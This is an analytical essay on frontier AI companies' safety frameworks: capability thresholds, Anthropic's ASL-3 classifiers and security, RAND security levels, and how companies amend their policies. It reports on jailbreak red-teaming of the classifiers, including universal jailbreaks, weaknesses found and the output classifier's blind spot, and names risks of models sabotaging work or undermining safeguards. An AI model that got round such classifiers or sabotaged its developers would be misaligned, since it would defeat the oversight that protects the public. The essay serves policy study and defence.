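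The trial was too small to show that AI gives novices no dangerous help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

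Even an exact answer would not have settled whether the models had crossed a threshold, because no company has said whether making a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed counts as helping "significantly". Karnofsky suggests that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent, and the AI group fell short of that. But his imagined attacker has six months, while the participants had 156 hours. On the other hand, a real attack would be harder than the study's tasks because the attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy materials and combine the tasks into one project.

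Trials also take long enough that newer models come out before the results do. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and participants got access to both partway through. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Anthropic makes the same complaint about laboratory studies in general, including one it supported.

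A company could avoid this by testing a model in a trial and delaying its release until the results are in, but the laboratory work alone took Hong and colleagues eight weeks. Without that delay, slow trials are mainly useful for learning how to interpret the quick tests. If a model with excellent scores gives novices little help in a trial, that is some reassurance about a later model with similar scores, but much less about one that is clearly better.

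### A threshold that changed as models approached it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply than its threshold for biology. Anthropic added it in October 2024 because it was concerned that models could take over the work of improving AI, and that progress would then speed up until nobody could assess or control the risks in time. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

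On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI R&D-4 capability threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

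Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and it has since revised this threshold twice. The February 2026 version described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the first, which is harder to reach because doubling the work put into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

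Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Two such years would give an improvement of 81 times (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving that in one year.

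The July revision also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to that rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, even though the tools account for half of the progress, because its concern is a process that keeps speeding up. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

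Anthropic removed the lower threshold, automating entry-level research, just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below that level. The only remaining threshold for AI research is much further away, and Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier ones that are easier to measure. A generous reading of this history is that the people who wrote the first version could not have foreseen these cases, and that each revision made the threshold fit the original worry better. Anthropic explained its changes publicly, and it now discusses the risk of misaligned models in regular Risk Reports whether or not a model crosses the threshold.

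The other two companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI's highest level for AI self-improvement requires either a research agent better than any human or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the speed-up a "lagging indicator". One of Google's thresholds applies when a model "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google's February 2025 version gave a doubling as an example of "substantially", but later versions dropped the example. Measurements of actual progress are harder to dispute than forecasts, but a company can make them only after the acceleration that the threshold was meant to warn about has started.

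### Scoring twelve frameworks for precision

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much this vagueness matters across the industry. They graded each company on 65 criteria, making 780 judgments in all, and published a quotation and a reason for each judgment. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 percent if it covers the point with few details, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may". The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the total, and within each group the more important criteria have more weight.

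| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 percent. The last column combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework. This framework would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by copying what their competitors have already written. Copying would help them least with thresholds. Even the combined framework scores only 39 percent for analysing risks, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less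 for stating their capability thresholds in numbers.

According to the study, such vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none scored above 50 percent for a clear commitment to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate. A reader can often find out who will make the decision and what reports they will see, but not which test result would lead them to decide against developing or releasing a model.

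These scores have limits besides the gap between documents and practice. The criteria reward a company for having a process, whether or not it is a good one, so a company that set a precise threshold far too high would still earn points for it. The scoring also involves judgment. The study reports that no company set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate, although xAI's August 2025 policy allowed a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, which carried out the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

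### Whether caution can replace precision

A reasonable defence of vague thresholds is that a precise number may measure the wrong thing. Leading models had already passed several of the example scores in xAI's first draft. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models that outperformed experts on written questions did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. A company could also game a fixed test by choosing easier questions or training its model on similar ones. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, partly because a fixed list might miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early.

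But numerical requirements make it possible to catch a failure. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It could identify such a small lapse only because its policy required tests every three months, rather than just "regular" testing.

A stronger defence is that a threshold doesn't need to be exact if the company applies the safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed it. Under this precautionary rule, uncertainty leads to more protection, and the company can't use a vague threshold as an excuse to wait for proof. Anthropic says it has taken this approach when its models came close to a threshold, including when it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

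OpenAI did something similar with Astra, an upcoming model that was unusually good at hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. OpenAI tightened security, monitored all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, the extra protection would have started more than three weeks later.

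This caution has drawbacks even when the danger turns out not to be real. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. (The threshold was only one reason for the new measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) Filters on biology questions can hinder legitimate scientists, which is presumably why Anthropic exempts some trusted users. Anthropic found the burden of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable but doubts that this will remain true at higher levels. More burdensome safeguards give companies a stronger incentive to conclude that the danger has been ruled out.

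Acting early also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic admits that it took precautions against a danger it could not show existed, which left it with a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act too.

The rule also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated its uncertainty about biology as a reason to apply the safeguards. In February 2026 it was also unsure about automated research, but it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and published the sabotage report as a partial substitute. Both decisions may have been sensible, but the policy did not specify in advance what should follow from each kind of uncertainty, so the result depended on who was deciding.

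At all three companies, insiders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Google leaves the decision to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the April 2026 version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

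Anthropic has gone somewhat further by promising Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside reviews of them. The research organisation GovAI welcomes the reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. An outside review is compulsory if the trust asks for one, or if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research.

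## Safeguards promised before anyone has designed them

Once a company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, it has to put the promised safeguards in place. Companies have specified these safeguards in advance by listing the measures they will take, naming the attackers that the safeguards must withstand, or promising an argument that the risk is acceptable and specifying who has to approve it.

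### A list, an outcome or an argument

Anthropic's policy of February 2026, which it has since revised in places, contains an example of each.

| Form | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| List of measures | For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its filters, its vetting of exempt users, and its rewards for people who report weaknesses | Whether each measure exists |
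| Outcome | For new weapons, Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced teams should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights | Whether anyone is known to have done it |
| Approved argument | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate | Whether the report exists, who approved it and whether the published reasoning holds up |

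A list is the easiest of these to audit, but a company can complete every item and still be easy to attack.

An outcome is closer to what the public cares about, but outsiders can test only some outcomes. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and one trick that works on most dangerous questions would refute a company's claim that its model resists jailbreaks. Many failed attempts support the claim without proving it. But outsiders can't try to steal a model's weights without breaking the law, and a company might not notice a theft by a skilled intelligence service.

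An argument can be adapted to any model, including one that nobody foresaw. But a reader who finds the argument weak can only disagree with the company and cannot point to a breach. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually judge these arguments. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, published with a review by METR. The policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4, so no decision depended on the result.

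Anthropic's 2023 policy mostly listed measures for ASL-3. In October 2024, the company replaced much of the list with a required outcome. By 2026, it preferred to rely on arguments for future models because it had found lists of controls "overly rigid".

### ASL-3 on paper

When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard in September 2023, it trained Claude to refuse harmful requests and used a classifier to flag harmful messages, but jailbreaks were still easy to find.

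Anthropic promised much more for the first model to reach ASL-3. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each dangerous topic trying to get the system to give help that significantly enabled a catastrophe, and would have to fail. Anthropic would also use "classifiers or similar technologies" to detect misuse, keep records for at least 30 days and fix new weaknesses promptly. Its security would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights, and would make theft expensive even for a state. Anthropic expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It knew roughly what kinds of measures it would need, but not whether they would work.

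Under the October 2024 version, an ASL-3 model had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities. Anthropic had to show this by meeting seven criteria, such as layered defences, attacks by its own testers and quick repairs. It also published a non-binding plan with four layers: control over who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring by stronger models, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks. The system it launched seven months later looked much like this plan.

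### Building the classifiers

The real-time classifiers were the hardest part to build. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built them. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. One leaked fact would be of little use to an untrained person who wanted to make a weapon, because they would need help with many steps and couldn't tell good advice from bad.

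The researchers began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language categories of forbidden and permitted content. Scaling up production of a restricted chemical is forbidden, for example, but explaining school chemistry is allowed. A model without refusal training then wrote thousands of questions and answers in each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Without the permitted examples, a classifier tends to block harmless chemistry.

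To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, by the researchers' estimate, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which the researchers trained on chemical weapons, was more practical. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers also made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and use 23.7 percent more computing power.

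In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Four of them succeeded on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. The classifiers made universal jailbreaks slow and difficult to find but did not prevent them.

### Activation with Claude Opus 4

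After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. That model was Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

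Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, that was enough to require the new safeguards.

Anthropic then had to decide what "robust" meant. It acknowledged that several readings were reasonable and that it had no numerical target. It chose to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter readings, such as stopping every attack, because it thought the drawbacks would outweigh the benefit.

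Anthropic did make one unusually concrete forecast, that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available for no more than one day in every five to ten. That would be up to five to ten weeks a year, but Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, that it could patch a jailbreak soon after discovering it, and that most jailbreaks would make the model's answers worse. In one test, retraining the classifiers on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

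Participants in the two large tests had attacked earlier classifiers. The ones protecting Opus 4 were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new system might be less robust. When it tried attacks from earlier testing on a release candidate, the candidate blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

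Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access to the model weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a low enough limit would make them slow to copy and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing a theft.

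The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of staff would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" roles. (In the same month it narrowed the standard to exclude more kinds of insider.)

### What the next version of the classifiers showed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the original design further and found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. Four of the 13 could be exploited on all eight test questions. A large part of the problem was that the output classifier couldn't see the question, so it missed answers that looked harmless on their own.

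Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses but took about 50 percent more computing. The researchers then added a first check that uses less computing and runs on all traffic, so that only suspicious exchanges went to a more intensive one. They also used probes, very small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations and so need little extra computing.

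The final system used less than a fortieth as much computing power as the first question-and-answer classifier, and far less than the original pair. It flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got the protected model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

A detailed list from 2023 could not have included this design. If Anthropic had written the first version of the classifiers into its policy, it could have complied for years with a weaker and more expensive safeguard. The policy required an outcome instead, so Anthropic was free to switch. By February 2026 it could make a more precise promise of classifiers "at least as robust as" the originals, because there was now a real system to compare them with.

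### Whether ASL-3 constrained Anthropic

A requirement has to be specific to constrain a company, and the ASL-3 standard was only moderately specific. "Robust" is a vague word, and Anthropic both interpreted it and judged whether it had met the standard. But the standard did rule out what was normal in 2023. Anthropic would clearly have broken its promise if it had released Opus 4 with only refusal training while universal jailbreaks were easy to find.

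Anthropic also did most of what it had promised. It launched the model with working classifiers and stronger security, despite the gaps in testing and coverage.

It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic claims that the policy spurred the work on classifiers, and the timing gives this some support. In January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic was defending the policy's record, Sharma and colleagues wrote that they had done the work under the policy's commitments. The classifiers were also expensive at first, and they turned away some legitimate users.

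Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept it under ASL-2, having found that it did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. If Anthropic had added the classifiers to Opus 4 mainly for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, it would have had some reason to add them to Sonnet 4 as well. Treating the two models differently matched Anthropic's policy, which suggests that the policy influenced the decision, though a careful company without a policy might have made the same choice.

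xAI, which had no comparable standard and added filters to Grok 4 only after releasing it that summer, offers a rough comparison. The companies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. It does suggest that Anthropic would eventually have built some kind of filter anyway. The policy's likeliest effect was that Anthropic built a better one and had it ready before the release.

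### The levels above ASL-3

Anthropic never got this far with ASL-4. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but the detailed commitment was clearer about the dangerous abilities and the tests for them than about the safeguards. Anthropic did offer a "possible sketch" of the safeguards, in which stealing the weights would be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from many employees and from the model itself. Outside auditors would verify the safeguards, and Anthropic would have to make a positive case that the model would not undermine them. It thought the security measures would probably need new research and several years of planning.

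In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. When it activated ASL-3 two months later, its policy had a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left describing them to "a future update". It had specified only that ASL-4 security should protect the weights from states. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards before removing them in its February 2026 rewrite.

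Anthropic had promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold, so on paper it could not go ahead without that description. But Anthropic would also write the description, perhaps when it had a valuable model ready to release. The people writing it would know which standard the company could already meet, and might be tempted to choose that one.

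### RAND's security levels

Companies don't have to write their own definitions of good security. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, studied how to protect model weights from theft and interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skills and resources, and estimated how feasible each method of theft would be for each group. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct methods.

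The study then defines five security levels, each combining an outcome with a suggested list of measures. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and level 3 as enough to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Level 4 would protect against states, and level 5 against a leading state that has made the company a top-priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though companies don't publish this.

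RAND wanted a shared scale partly because of frameworks like Anthropic's. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of its security private, but policymakers still need to know which attackers it can stop. A shared scale also makes it harder for a company to lower its standard, because anyone who had read the definition of "level 5" would know that ordinary commercial security doesn't meet it.

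The aim of level 5, the highest security level, is clear, but Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that reaching it is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to achieve it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of detailed requirements.

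### Why Anthropic did not choose an easy definition

By early 2026 Anthropic feared that it could not put in place the safeguards it had in mind for higher levels without help from governments and other companies, and the US political climate was hostile to regulation. Anthropic wrote that it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

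Suppose Anthropic had defined ASL-4 security as ASL-3 plus twenty controls that it could install within a month. When a model crossed the threshold by being able to help a state design new weapons, Anthropic would install the controls and announce that it had activated ASL-4, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights. Anthropic would have kept its promise without achieving the promise's purpose, which was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Its staff would also have lost the incentive to develop anything better.

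Anthropic turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. This was more candid than defining the safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Outsiders would have found an easy definition harder to criticise, because the policy would have looked as strict as before. But a recommendation doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop if the company falls short of it.

### How far ahead a safeguard can be specified

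Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard about 20 months before applying it. That worked reasonably well because the basic techniques already existed. Anthropic was using a simple classifier in 2023, and much of the security consisted of established practices from other companies. Anthropic kept the broad types of measure on its 2023 list but changed the classifier's design within a year of its launch. It therefore seems that a company can usefully list its safeguards only about one level ahead, and even then it should leave the design open.

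Companies can name the attackers they need to stop long before they can design the safeguards. States with skilled hackers already exist, and the weights of a future model will still be files on computers that somebody could copy. RAND could therefore describe security level 5 before anyone knew how to reach it. Naming the attacker early also lets a company see how much work remains while there is still time to start. This works less well for the risk that a model will undermine the safeguards itself, because the attacker is then a model that nobody has built yet.

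If a company hasn't yet defined the safeguards for a capability level, it can still promise not to train or release a model at that level until it has, and set a deadline for defining them. The deadline needs to fall well before the model is ready. Otherwise the people defining the safeguards will already know which ones the company can meet and what it would lose under a stricter standard.

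## How companies change or suspend a framework before it binds

A company that promises a safeguard years ahead can change the promise before the safeguard is needed, even if it meant the promise when it made it. Economists explained why in the 1970s, in work on governments.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. The government announces that it won't pay for dams, which would keep people away if they believed it. But they can see that once a town exists, the government would rather build dams than let it flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the plan was best when the government announced it but not when the time came to carry it out, even though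 the government's aims hadn't changed and nothing had surprised it.

A company that promises to pause AI development benefits early and has to make the sacrifice later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an exchange about what Anthropic gained from its promises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the company and its staff had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought the promises had probably been used to dismiss critics and agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he questioned the claim about voluntary rules. A company keeps benefits like these whether or not it later pauses. Once a model crosses the threshold for pausing, the company's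 main selfish reason to keep its promise is that people will trust its next one.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules for monetary and fiscal policy to be simple, so that everyone could see when a government broke one, and slow to change. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after a two-year delay.

AI companies have a better excuse for changing their minds than the government in the example, because they may learn that a threat is smaller than they thought or that another safeguard works better. It helps to ask whether a company made a change because it learned something new about the danger or because keeping the promise was burdensome.

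### Three costs

Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the company doesn't yet have the safeguard that its framework requires. It can comply, which costs C in delay, staff and lost sales. It can break the rule openly, which costs B in lost trust, resignations and perhaps legal trouble. Or it can amend the rule, which costs A in procedure and criticism. If it cares only about these costs, it complies only if C is no more than either of the others:

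C ≤ A and C ≤ B

The following numbers are invented. A new model would earn $100 million a week, and the safeguard will take ten weeks longer to finish than the model, so waiting for it would cost $1,000 million in lost earnings (C). Openly breaking the rule would cost $1,500 million. Amending the rule a year early would cost $100 million, and amending it once the model is finished would cost $600 million.

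| When the company seeks the change | Rule for amendments | A, in $ millions | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year early | Change takes effect at once | 100 | Amend |
| Model ready | Change takes effect at once | 600 | Amend |
| Model ready | 26 weeks' notice | 600 + 2,600 = 3,200 | Comply |
| Model ready | An outside body must approve, and refuses half the time | 600 + 500 = 1,100 | Comply |
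| A year early | 26 weeks' notice | 100 | Amend |
| A year early | An outside body must approve, and refuses half the time | 100 + 500 = 600 | Amend |

The company loses the extra $2,600 million by holding the model back for 26 weeks. The extra $500 million is the expected cost of having to comply anyway, given a one in two chance that the company fails to get approval.

A company that amends its framework a year before the rule applies is likely to face little criticism, because no named model has triggered the rule yet. Critics can only say that the company has weakened a promise about the future, and the company can plausibly reply that it has learned something since. If it waits until a model is ready, journalists can point out that the amendment came just before the launch and suggest that the company changed the rule to release the model.

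Notice periods and outside approval constrain late changes to a framework much more than early ones. A company that expects a rule to become a problem can give notice and wait out the period while the model is still in training. A ban on changes that benefit a model already in training would partly close this gap. The company could still amend the rule before training began, but it would have to do so before it knew much about what the model could do.

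Under this model, companies will also keep some promises however easy they are to amend. If the safeguard delayed the launch by only half a day, complying would be less of a burden than even the quietest amendment. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were a much greater burden than that, but the company still found them reasonable and kept them when it rewrote the rest of its policy.

Anthropic's rules for amending its framework do little to deter changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised to update the public text before a change took effect. Since February 2026, Anthropic has only had to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. None of these versions sets a minimum notice period or bars changes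 that loosen requirements for a model already in training. The main deterrent is therefore criticism from employees and outsiders.

### A footnote eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. It changed which thieves the standard's security measures had to stop. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from that requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

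A footnote defines a "sophisticated" person by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covered employees who couldn't get this access, but no longer covered those best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It said the main danger behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, and that the other danger, from models that automate research, mostly involved sabotage by the model itself and did not depend on theft.

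These arguments are about the threat rather than the cost, so the change may have been a correction. Still, a single employee who stole and published the weights would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic did add controls against insiders, and it may have been able to meet the old wording too. Outsiders can't tell, because it changed the wording before it had to show that it complied.

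Anthropic changed a technical definition in a footnote days before a launch and called the change "a minor revision". The amendment did the company little harm even so close to the launch, which the simple model does not account for. Such a change is hard to explain in a headline, so a company may not have to wait for a quiet year to make one.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opened with a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise.

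A table replaces it, listing the thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of what its rivals do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to taking the industry-wide steps on its own.

Anthropic's own plans are close to the industry recommendations for known biological weapons, where it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard. The gap is much wider for models that automate AI research. The industry recommendation for these models is that developers make a strong argument that no user, including a team backed by a major state, could cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. The argument should also cover malicious employees with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive. Version 2.2 had left many of these people out of the ASL-3 standard.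 Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development and have AI search them for problems, examine its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal search for jailbreaks, and report on all of this.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the required safeguards are not ready? | For ASL-3, Anthropic uses equally strong interim measures. Failing that, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and it does not train equally capable models until security is in place | Anthropic reports the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it |
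| What must follow if AI dramatically speeds up AI research? | At minimum, security that would stop states from stealing the weights | Anthropic's own projects; security against states is a recommendation to the industry |
| What if rivals have weaker safeguards? | Anthropic might lower its own | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

The rewrite added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it can't reach it. In the Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, Anthropic must state the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, say whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must also acknowledge when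 a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make that model's contribution look small.

The Roadmap has produced results that outsiders can check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with rewards it offered from April to September. It had met two other goals by April. A goal with a date and a measure is more precise than much of the old policy, but if Anthropic misses one, the only consequence is embarrassment, and it can keep training and releasing models.

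Anthropic attributed the rewrite mainly to a collective action problem, in which one careful company pauses while others carry on. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

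Anthropic's stated reason is mostly about what it would lose and achieve by acting alone. It had not found that the dangers were smaller, and it still recommends the stricter safeguards to everyone. This is close to the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, except that Anthropic had also misjudged how much governments would do. The timing also fits the simple model, since Anthropic amended the promise while it could still say that no model had triggered it. That was already becoming harder to say, as Anthropic had struggled two weeks earlier to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research.

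Thomas said that Anthropic staff had widely seen early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 after that, and both still contained the old promise.

### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
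- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** let the Long Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** changed the threshold for automated research again and reduced the number of staff who must see full Risk Reports.

The changes both tighten and loosen the framework. Version 3.2 gave the trust power over reviews but not over amendments. The new weapons threshold is stricter about damage, because it covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19. The February version covered only damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. But the threshold is looser about what a model can do before crossing it. A model must now be able to replace scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world,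 whereas before it only had to significantly help a team of experts.

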